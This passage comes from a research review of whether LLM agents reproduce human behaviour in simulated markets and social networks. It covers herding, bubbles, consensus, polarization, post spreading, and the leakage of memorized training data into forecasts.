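This made the LLMs miss profits. With slow price adjustment, herding was the best choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. The professionals herded in about a tenth of the cases where it was their best choice. Hansen and Lee also tried a fixed price, as in the example with Ann, Bob and Carol. Copying was then best in about a third of decisions, but the LLMs followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

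Hansen and Lee then told the agents in the prompt when herding was profitable. With slow price adjustment, the agents now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units. A firm would presumably also tune its trading agents for profit, so deployed agents may not act as independently as an untuned model does.

The agents were also sensitive to the colours used to label signals, which should not matter. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed both signals 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and Claude 3.5 traded against its signals in every decision. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much the same under both schemes.

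### Bubbles in an asset with a known value

Experiments on bubbles need an asset whose value participants can work out. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025; also titled *LLM Trading*) used a share that pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so the share is worth 14 throughout.

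Human traders still paid far more than LLM traders. Henning and colleagues compared nineteen markets of people with markets of 20 identical LLM agents. The average human price had a mean squared distance from 14 of 430, or a typical error of about 21. For the LLMs, the typical error ranged from 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 with GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 0.9 and Grok-2 at 4.2.

The shape of the price path also varied by model. Grok-2's prices rose and crashed as prices in human markets do, though far less steeply. GPT-3.5's prices rose steadily and never crashed, which was rare in the human markets. Gemini 1.5 Pro's prices fell well below 14 and then recovered, which never happened in the human markets.

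Henning and colleagues also report that the LLMs' trading strategies varied less than people's. The variance of final portfolio values ranged from 23 with GPT-4o to 50 with Mistral Large, or a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 on portfolios worth roughly 680. Agents this similar have little reason to trade. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but the third had a noticeable bubble that peaked lower than those in human markets.

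Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same market with fourteen LLMs and came to a different conclusion. The price, averaged over all models and runs, rose above 14 and then fell back, as in human experiments. Their agents sold winners too readily and expected recent price changes to continue. When the price had risen 10% in the latest period, their forecasts for the next ten periods were about 6 percentage points higher.

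The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, results varied greatly by model, so the average depends on which models a researcher includes. Ouyang and Sui's mean squared error was 0.001 with DeepSeek V3 and 114 with Llama 3.1 70B, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05. Even 114 is about a quarter of the error for human traders in Henning and colleagues' markets, although those markets ran for ten more periods.

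Ouyang and Sui also made the bubbles larger or smaller with prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular biases. Bubbles as large as those human traders produce could therefore result from calibration.

### When forecasts drive the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found LLM bubbles of human size in a market where participants only forecast prices. They recreated a laboratory market by Hommes and colleagues (2008), in which six participants predict the price for fifty periods and earn more the more accurate they are. If $\bar p^{\,e}$ is the average forecast for the next period, the current price is

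$$p=\frac{\bar p^{\,e}+3}{1.05}.$$

The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its value is 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so a forecast far above the asset's value can still be close to the price. A participant who forecasts 60 while the others forecast 100 earns nothing, because forecasts that are off by more than 7 get no reward.

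Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human markets had one. Four of the 15 LLMs (o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced a bubble in every run, Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs, and the other ten never did. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets run with GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash.

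Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most prone to bubbles, because weaker models do not extrapolate trends aggressively enough and stronger ones work out the asset's value. As evidence, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with step-by-step reasoning switched on but not with it switched off. Memory may also have helped the stronger models, since several recognized the original experiment.

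Qwen3-14B matched people best overall. Its average overpricing was 325% of the asset's value, against 240% in the human markets. But its bubbles peaked after about 7 periods, against 16 for people, and the price then took about 9 periods to halve, against 3. Checking only whether a bubble forms would not reveal this difference in timing.

Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different LLMs in one market, only two of which formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, and bubbles formed in 52% of the 50 runs. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60 but soon switched to trying to predict the others' forecasts. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend when it traded with Qwen3-14B agents, but more cautiously, and the bubbles formed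 more slowly. A model that prices an asset correctly among copies of itself may therefore add to a bubble among other traders.

According to Saxena and colleagues, the earlier paper *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to feedback, behaving differently depending on whether high forecasts raised or lowered the price, although the agents varied less than people.

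### Copying songs and analysts

The strongest evidence that LLMs follow a crowd comes from an experiment without a market. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each LLM agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, the agents also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or sorted by popularity. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight separate groups of 720 agents with each ordering to see whether different songs would win. For comparison, they ran one group of 1,440 agents without the counts.

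When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from the choices agents made independently. Averaged over 13 models, this shift was about nine times as large as among people, or about four times as large when the songs were also sorted by popularity. In all 13 models, once the songs were sorted this way, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently.

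Models that reason before answering were less susceptible. In the sorted lists, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. The comparison is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the LLMs only read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark.

Hu and Zhao (*Fin-Bias*, 2026) tested a financial version of the same tendency. They gave LLMs 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time without the opening sentence, which states the analyst's rating, and 94.6% of the time with it. Including that sentence cut disagreements by more than half. Models also moved toward fake ratings that contradicted the rest of the report.

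Analysts in this sample were right only about 33% of the time, compared with 40% for a model that always answered "neutral". Following an analyst's rating can still be reasonable when the rating is informative. The experiment shows that LLMs defer to opinions in their prompts, but this is not herding in the strict sense because the agents never see each other's choices. If many LLMs read the same report, their trades would be correlated even if none of them followed another.

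### Giving LLMs human habits through the prompt

A neutral prompt may simulate people poorly, but giving agents a personality did little to help in Hansen and Lee's experiment. When the price adjusted fully, agents told to act as a typical human, driven partly by greed and fear, followed both signals in 90% of decisions and never herded. Agents told to be perfectly rational followed both signals in 59% of decisions, and the finance professionals in only 46%. The "human" prompt therefore made agents behave less like real people than the "perfectly rational" prompt did.

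Explicit trading instructions work much better. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with an order book and prompted LLMs to act as value investors, momentum traders, market makers and other types. The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. A speculator, for example, calculated from the dividend and interest rate that a share was worth $28, saw a price of $29 and offered to sell at $29.50.

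In Lopez-Lira's simulated market, some mixes of trader types produced bubbles and others produced slow reactions to information. The researcher chooses how many momentum traders to include, and so partly determines whether a bubble forms. Such a bubble shows how the chosen strategies interact, but not how often real people would adopt them.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* tested whether agents change strategy as behavioural finance predicts. Thirty-two agents traded five large US stocks through 2024, each starting as either a fundamental or a technical trader. Every ten trading days, an agent could switch to the other style. The prompts gave half the agents each of four traits:

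- loss aversion, which should make them keep their current style after losses;
- herding, which should draw them to the more popular style;
- sensitivity to wealth, which should draw them to the style that has recently earned more;
- sensitivity to mispricing, which should make them fundamental traders when prices are far from estimated value.

For each trait, the study compared the 16 agents that had it with the 16 that did not, using four LLMs. Loss aversion had the predicted effect in all four. In 76% to 84% of random pairings, the loss-averse agent scored higher on the relevant measure than the agent without the trait. Herding had a significant effect only in Qwen 2.5, sensitivity to wealth only in GPT-4o mini, and sensitivity to mispricing in none.

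The two isolated successes are weak evidence. Both had a p-value of 0.04, and they were among twelve tests. If none of the three traits had any effect, two or more significant results would still occur about 12% of the time. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because agents told to herd only had to do so more than agents without that instruction. The study compared the agents' behavior with theory and had no data on how often real investors switch.

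### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of model explains much of the variation, since the same forecasting market had no bubbles with some LLMs and a bubble in every run with others. Market design also matters. GPT-4o mini's pricing error in Ouyang and Sui's market was typically about 74% of the share's value, one of the largest there. In the forecasting market, where bubbles should start more easily, it overpriced the asset by only 26% on average.

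| Experiment | Information of one's own | Information about others | Cost of following others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | Past trades and the price | High if the price adjusts fully, otherwise often none |
| Henning and colleagues; Ouyang and Sui | Dividends and interest rate, the same for all | Past prices and trading volume | A loss for whoever still holds overpriced shares at the end |
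| Saxena and colleagues | Dividends and interest rate, the same for all | Past prices | None while the trend lasts |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Titles, lyrics and an assigned taste in music | Number of recommendations | None |
| Hu and Zhao | A long report on the company | One analyst's rating | None |

Prices can explain only some of these conflicting results. The songs and the forecasting market are consistent with LLMs following others when nothing penalizes it and stopping when the price makes it expensive. But in Hansen and Lee's fixed-price version, LLMs almost never copied others, even though copying carried no penalty and was often profitable.

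A better explanation may be how easily an agent can turn its own information into an answer. If a signal is right 70% of the time, the agent can calculate in one line that the asset is worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Many of the agents' explanations in Hansen and Lee's experiment contain this calculation. Agents have no such formula for picking the best of 48 song titles or judging whether a long company report is bullish, so a popularity count or an expert's rating influences them more.

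Researchers could test this explanation by repeating Hansen and Lee's experiment with the same signals presented as ambiguous news stories instead of stated probabilities. If LLMs then herded, their independence in the original experiment would be weak evidence of how they trade in real markets, where nobody tells them how accurate their information is.

### Herding in the laboratory and in simulated stock markets

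Builders of LLM stock markets often say their simulations reproduce human crowd behaviour, such as the wave of selling in TwinMarket's rumour experiment. But in the closest laboratory comparison with finance professionals, LLMs ignored what other traders did. Both findings can be true because the simulated markets differ from the laboratory in several ways.

TwinMarket's investors have human trading habits written into their profiles. They also read other investors' arguments, which resemble Hu and Zhao's analyst ratings more than a bare list of trades. When they all receive the same bad news, they can sell together without copying anyone. Itkin's fitted version of a TwinMarket trader responded to other investors' behavior, so some of the herding may be real, but the designers may have introduced it through the prompt.

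Putting TwinMarket's investors, with their profiles, through Cipriani and Guarino's experiment would directly test whether they can stand in for people. If they behave like the finance professionals, they should follow both signals about half the time and herd in about one decision in twenty. Retail investors may behave differently, so TwinMarket would ideally have its own human benchmark.

A simulation of AI agents would instead need the instructions that firms would really give, since Hansen and Lee's agents began to herd once their prompt stated that herding was profitable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether LLM agents herd more when a market is under stress.

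## Do societies of LLM agents reproduce known social regularities?

TwinMarket's investors trade and read each other's posts. Other simulations include only the social network, and researchers check them for regularities known from real groups: people adopt the majority's view, like-minded groups become more extreme, a few accounts get most of the attention, and some posts spread much further than others. LLM agents show most of these patterns in some form, but few teams have compared the size of the effects with human data. Those that have found large errors as well as matches.

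### How a group of LLMs reaches agreement

The most precise result concerns consensus. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) split a group of agents evenly between two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z". One agent at a time sees the randomly assigned names and current opinions of all the others, then chooses which opinion to support. The prompt calls the others "friends" but gives no reason to agree with them.

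Let $m$ be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is approximately

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right],$$

where $\beta$, the majority force, depends on the LLM and the size of the group. If 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta=2$, the next agent picks that opinion 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. A lasting majority therefore needs $\beta$ above 1.

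Unanimity needs more than that. With $\beta=2$, an agent that sees a unanimous list still picks the other opinion 1.8% of the time. That rarely matters among ten agents, but a group of 1,000 would have about 18 dissenters at any moment. In general, the expected number of dissenters is about $Ne^{-2\beta}$, which falls below one when

$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N.$$

This is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive for full consensus. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

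In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, $\beta$ falls as the group grows, while the threshold rises. The two meet at the critical group size, beyond which unanimity would take impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning had larger critical sizes.

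They compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships that a human can maintain. This is only an analogy, because no human group did the same task. The formula isn't specific to people or LLMs, since physicists use it to describe how atoms in a magnet align.

### Is it a limit on agreement or on counting?

Itkin repeated the measurement in July 2026 with six models and traced the critical size to how well a model reads a long list. All the models recognized a large majority, such as 75% to 25%, at every group size, but some responded less to a small majority as the list grew.

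| Model | Critical size, De Marzo and colleagues | Critical size, Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | About 30 (version 3) | About 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | None |
| Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | Not tested | None |

Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the newest reasoning models in the test, identified even small majorities without error. When Itkin then gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, the model's majority force no longer fell as the group grew, and the limit disappeared.

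The two columns differ partly because the studies define the limit differently. Itkin counts a limit only where $\beta$ falls below 1, so that no lasting majority forms, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. DeepSeek's $\beta$, for example, stays near 1.9 at every size, which is enough to keep about 97% of any large group on one side, but its critical size would be about 45 under the unanimity rule. Itkin also warns that the method overestimates $\beta$ in small groups, so the split between models with and without a limit is more reliable than the exact critical sizes.

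De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected poor counting as an explanation. They asked models for the most frequent letter in a sequence with a nearly even split, and GPT-4o was right 76% of the time with 501 letters. If poor counting explained its choice of opinions, it would have scored about 60% or less. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not reach consensus even in small groups, scored 80%.

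The two findings are compatible if GPT-4o can count a list when asked to but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its opinion. Another of Itkin's checks is consistent with this explanation. When the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o's performance did not decline with group size. The tally may work because the model no longer has to count.

The prompt's format therefore matters when simulating people. Real platforms usually show a count of likes, not a list of everyone who liked a post. GPT-4o agents may form a divided society if they are given the list, but may reach consensus if they are given the count.

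When the options were "yes" and "no", models were so biased towards "yes" that the formula no longer fitted. Political opinions also carry meaning, so a majority force measured with random letters may not predict how agents will debate immigration or taxes.

### Polarization

Group polarization is psychologists' term for the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after they talk. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 196 agents in *OASIS*, a simulator of X and Reddit. The agents, prompted to start with cautious views, discussed whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel or keep producing ordinary ones. Every ten time steps, another LLM compared their current advice with their original advice, and it judged that the advice was becoming more cautious. The shift was larger with a model stripped of its safety training.

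The direction is right, but the test included no human discussion for comparison. The result could also be simple text continuation, since an LLM that has just read many cautious posts in its prompt may write another cautious one. A second group that answered the same questions without seeing any posts would show how much the discussion contributed.

Polarization can also mean that a society divides into opposing camps. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that thousands of LLM agents formed clusters of like-minded contacts and polarized in a human-like way. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), groups of ChatGPT agents moved to extreme positions when they heard mostly from agents who agreed with them.

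These results are consistent with the finding that LLMs converge on a majority, because the agents see different things. If two communities follow De Marzo and colleagues' formula with a high $\beta$, but each sees only its own members, each will reach consensus, and half the time they will settle on opposite opinions. The same one-parameter rule can therefore produce either consensus or two camps, depending on whose opinions each agent sees.

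Memory may also contribute to polarization. In Itkin's simplified version of AgentSociety, a simulated city of LLM agents, most of the polarization disappeared when the agents no longer remembered their past interactions. That memory was an assumption of the simplified model, so Itkin then measured it in DeepSeek. A new message moved the agent's attitude about 27% of the way towards the sender's, and earlier messages had about half as much influence.

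*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) put 122 people into a social network whose other users were LLM agents. Participants in polarized networks perceived more emotion and stronger group identity, and expressed less uncertainty. This is good evidence that LLM posts can affect readers the way polarized debate does, but it doesn't show that LLM agents become polarized for the same reasons as people.

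### How posts spread

OASIS's best comparison with real data concerns reposts. Its builders took 198 real posts from two collections of Twitter rumours, each with 100 to 700 users involved. They gave the agents those users' profiles, earlier posts, follower links and usual hours of activity, then compared how the post spread in the simulation and in reality. They used three measures:

- scale, the number of users who took part;
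- depth, the length of the longest chain of reposts;
- maximum breadth, the largest number of users at any one step of the chain.

The normalized error was about 30%. Scale and breadth were close to the real values on average, but the simulated chains were too short. These averages understate the error in individual cases, because too much spread in one case can cancel too little in another.

The error in depth suggests that posts don't spread among the agents the way they do among real users. If ten people repost directly from a celebrity, the chain has a depth of one, while if each reposts from the person before, the depth is ten. The scale is the same in both cases, but a platform trying to stop a rumour would need different measures. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to the simplified recommendation system and user profiles, which capture celebrities better than the people in between.

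The simulation's match with real spreading depends heavily on its real inputs. When Yang and colleagues made every agent equally active at all hours, instead of using the recorded habits, the simulation no longer reproduced real spreading accurately. When they removed the recommendation system, posts spread much less. They did not replace the LLM with agents that repost at a fixed rate, so nobody knows how much of the match depends on the LLM.

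A much-cited result from Smallville, a 2023 simulation of a town of 25 LLM agents, has a similar problem. One agent's invitation to a Valentine's party reached 13 of the 25, and five attended. In Itkin's reconstruction, the average number of agents who heard about the party was about 7 when everyone had four acquaintances, 11.4 with about six, and 19 with ten. All 25 heard when everyone could talk to everyone. The published figure of 13 is therefore at least as much evidence about who knew whom as about how the agents talk.

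OASIS also simulated a million users to compare how true and false news spread. It paired four official news stories with false versions and had the same popular accounts post both. In all four pairs, the false version led to more related posts. This agrees with a well-known finding from Twitter that false news spreads further than true news, but four pairs are a small sample. If truth made no difference, the false version would still lead to more posts in all four pairs about one time in sixteen. The false versions may also have led to more posts because they were more exciting, rather than because they were false.

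### Votes and unequal attention

On Reddit, users vote comments up or down. OASIS used agents to repeat an experiment in which researchers give some comments an initial upvote or downvote and see whether later users follow it. Comments that started with an upvote ended with scores close to those in the human experiment, but comments that started with a downvote scored much lower with agents than with people. People tended to correct an undeserved downvote, while the agents gave fewer likes or added dislikes.

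Yang and colleagues conclude that people think more critically than the agents do. The ranking formula may also contribute. For a post with $u$ upvotes and $d$ downvotes, submitted at time $t$, OASIS uses

$$h=\log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,1)\big)+\mathrm{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000},$$

with time in seconds and $t_0$ in December 2005. For a post from 2024, the last term is about 13,000. A new post with one upvote therefore scores about 13,000, one without votes scores 0, and one with a downvote scores about −13,000. If the experiment ranked comments this way on real dates, a single downvote sent a comment to the bottom, where few agents could see it and correct the score. Showing every comment to the same number of agents would separate this effect from the LLM's own response to a downvote.

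Unequal attention is an even weaker test, because OASIS builds it in. When the simulator generates a large population, it links ordinary users to a core of popular accounts to reproduce the skewed distribution of followers found on real platforms. The feed then favours posts with many likes and authors with many followers. Popular accounts would probably stay popular even if the agents reposted at random.

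New links are a fairer test, since the agents choose them. In OASIS, the new links formed visible clusters, but the paper does not compare these clusters with those in real networks. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) cites a study by Chang and colleagues, which found that LLMs generate networks with a realistic structure but too many links between people with the same politics. A simulation with that bias would exaggerate polarization even if every agent discussed politics realistically.

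### AgentSociety and the hurricane

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, simulated a city of more than 10,000 agents, with 5 million interactions. They studied polarization, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane, and reported that the outcomes align with real-world experimental results. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (2025), which uses the same software, reports strong alignment with three real experiments.

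The clearest comparison with recorded behaviour comes from a simulation of how Hurricane Dorian affected Columbia, South Carolina, in 2019. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, 1,000 agents received weather updates, their activity fell to about 30% and then recovered, and their daily trips over nine days closely followed the real pattern.

A one-line rule could reproduce the agents' sensible decision to stay at home when they read that a hurricane is coming. The weather largely determines the shape of the curve over nine days. A harder test would be to predict who goes out anyway, or how behaviour differs between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

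### Predicting what one real user will write

Researchers can compare social media agents with real people one at a time, as with the surveys of real households. Münker and colleagues collected political posts and replies on X, in English and German, from the first half of 2023. They had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, write what a given politician would post about a topic, or what a given user would reply to a post. They scored the texts with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the generated text overlaps with the real one in short word sequences.

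With prompting alone, English replies scored 0.019. Fine-tuning the model on real replies raised this score to 0.239 and the correlation between the sentiment of generated and real replies from 0.39 to 0.59. German scores rose only from 0.005 to 0.021. Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting alone, which most social simulations rely on, is often not realistic enough, and that a simulation validated in one language or setting may fail in another.

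They also trained a model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German. The English figure probably overstates how well the model predicts replies, because the test treats every unanswered post as a decision not to reply, even though the user may never have seen it. A model could score well just by learning whose posts each user reads.

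*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It kept the 650 test users for each language out of the training data entirely, then had models with about 8 billion parameters predict each user's latest comment. The table shows how far Llama 3.1's predictions were from the real English comments in meaning, where 0 is identical.

| What the model knows about the user | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on other users |
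|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| A generated biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Up to 29 earlier comments | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Biography and earlier comments | 0.420 | 0.397 |

A fine-tuned model given no information about the user did as well as a model without fine-tuning that was given both a biography and the user's earlier comments. After a model had been fine-tuned on comments from X, adding all the available information about the user reduced the distance by only 5%, so most of the apparent realism comes from imitating a typical commenter.

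Without fine-tuning, the model given only a biography wrote comments almost five times as long as the real ones. This matters because many simulations, including TwinMarket, define their agents through written profiles. Fine-tuning does not reliably make the comments more realistic. In German, it hardly changed the distance between generated and real comments, and in Luxembourgish it made the comments more realistic in form but moved their meaning further from that of the real ones.

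The highest achievable score is unknown. One user answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life", while the fine-tuned model predicted that they would tell the author to be grateful for having a job, but the same person might have written something quite different on another day. A close friend's predictions would be a useful benchmark. Larger models might also do better.

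Errors in simulating individual people can cancel out in the totals, but not if all the agents are wrong in the same direction, for example if a political label in the prompt makes every agent a caricature. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) links polarization in simulated societies to the way researchers construct such personas.

### Societies of AI agents as such

Some experiments study AI agents themselves rather than using them as stand-ins for people. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study by members of De Marzo's team in which models compared the lengths of lines, as people did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. The models made no mistakes alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more to "scientists" and "judges"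 than to "kids" and "chatbots". A group's authority also affects how much people conform, so LLMs reproduce this social regularity.

In the other study, 50 agents discussed opinions with real content, and each had its own leanings and a tendency to follow the majority. The groups often settled for long periods on positions that most members would have rejected alone. A few agents that stubbornly supported such a position could convert the others, which kept it even after the stubborn agents left. Testing one model at a time would not reveal this. However, De Marzo told Dolan that the original experiment had no memory, stakes or correct answer, and that following a majority does not show that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

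Public platforms for AI agents could show whether the same happens outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026, AI agents write the posts, but people set them up. An owner can tell an agent what to post or run many agents at once, so a burst of similar posts could come from agents copying each other or from one person's instructions. A study would need to group accounts by owner and separate requested posts from unprompted ones. Unequal attention would again be weak evidence, because a forum that ranks posts by votes can produce it with almost any users. The response to a random downvote would be more informative, because OASIS's agents and real people responded differently to one.

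## Could a match come from memorized data or the prompt?

A simulated market or society can match real data for reasons that have little to do with how its agents decide. The LLM's training data may have described the outcome. The prompt may describe the behaviour that the researcher later reports as a result. Or the researcher may have tried many versions of the simulation and kept one that matched.

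Memorized data is the biggest problem in simulations of real periods. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it covers more than three of the five months that TwinMarket simulates. If agents remember roughly where prices went and trade accordingly, the simulated prices will follow the real ones and have all the same stylized facts, even those that random traders don't reproduce. A market of invented companies, like ASFM's, avoids this problem, although its agents may still remember what researchers have written about markets.

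### What LLMs remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past values of economic and financial series. The model gave unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, for some dates, the exact level of the S&P 500. Its recall was better for well-known stocks and recent periods, and stopped at the training cutoff.

Telling an agent that it is June 2023 does not remove what the model memorized about July. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff. After that cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though that figure can't be based on more than a few quarters.

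They also argue that once a model has seen an outcome, nobody can tell from its answers how well it forecasts. A correct forecast could come from skill or recall. A wrong one is also ambiguous, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Simulations of people have the same problem, since an LLM that makes human-looking mistakes about 2023 may have seen what happened and be imitating someone who hasn't.

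Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much memory contributes to forecasts. They gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B nothing but a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of memory is the total probability of the two definite answers:

$$\text{LAP}=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}.$$

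On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan. For that day, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Average LAP fell almost to zero right after the model's cutoff in December 2023.

The model's readings of news headlines predicted the next day's returns better where LAP was high. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the prediction by about a third. In 2024, after the cutoff, LAP made no significant difference.

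### Testing for leakage

*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with LLMs, argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. The most direct design uses only data from after the model's training data ends.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (*Profit Mirage*, 2025) ran five trading systems on GPT-4o over two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by almost the same amount. The systems' Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. The drop is consistent with leakage, but its size is uncertain. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five results are not independent because the systems shared one model and one market.

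The cutoff can be uncertain. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated when models' memory of market outcomes ends. Among seven models with a published cutoff, memory ended earlier than the vendor stated for five, by up to eight months, and a month later for one. A period after the stated date is therefore usually safe. But when memory ends before that date, comparing results from before and after it counts some unremembered months as remembered, and so underestimates the leakage.

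New models also leave little unseen data to test on. If a model's training data ended six months ago, only about 125 trading days are available, which is too few to measure the slow decay of autocorrelation in volatility.

Renaming the assets and dates makes older data usable again. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents data on large Chinese stocks. With the real stock codes, one model proposed buying more of a "defensive blue-chip", although the data contained only prices, volumes and statistics computed from them. With invented codes and the same numbers, it did not trade in any of the 25 tests. When ten LLMs tried to identify both the stock and the date from the renamed data, the best succeeded in 1.5% of cases.

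Yet replacing real names and dates with invented ones hardly changed returns. When the benchmark's main test model could research the market with tools, its median return was −2.1% with the real names and dates and −1.8% with the invented ones. The model had apparently memorized the companies' reputations but nothing that helped it make a profit.

Text is much harder to disguise than prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a company's earnings call, and GPT-4o still recognized it as a call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, from the first quarter of 2018. The model identified Apple in all of that company's disguised calls, and the exact quarter in 93% of them. The agents in TwinMarket and *MarketSim* read news, so changing the names alone would probably not hide the period from them.

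Researchers can also alter the history and see whether the agents react. Li, Zeng and colleagues changed prices, news and financial indicators around important dates for ten US stocks, and 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions should have changed, since changing an indicator doesn't necessarily turn a good investment into a bad one.

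Jia's version is cleaner because it changes only the date. Models read a monthly summary of the US economy and wrote bullish or bearish hypotheses about the market. Jia measured how much more often the hypotheses were bearish in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than in calm years. Jia then gave the summaries false dates, five and a half years off. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one. A simulated crash set in 2008 could therefore be due in large part to the date in the prompt.

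Leakage does not explain everything that LLMs get right. Some developers train separate models only on text up to a given year, which keeps later events out of the training data. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, compare one such model, whose trading signals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, with two unrestricted models at 1.53 and 1.76. They conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a model trained without later text earned 86% of the return of a version trained with it. Ren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 earned more when headlines did not name the company, because its general knowledge of the company was a distraction.

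All these figures come from forecasting tasks, and the share due to memory varies by task. Running TwinMarket on a model trained only on text from before June 2023 would show how much of its fit to the real index remains without memorized data.

### Recognizing the experiment

Agents can't remember prices from an invented market, but they may still recognize the purpose of the research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audited 576 simulations of collective behaviour. It showed the simulations' instructions to six recent LLMs, which correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. For about 63% of the market simulations, at least half of the LLMs identified the purpose.

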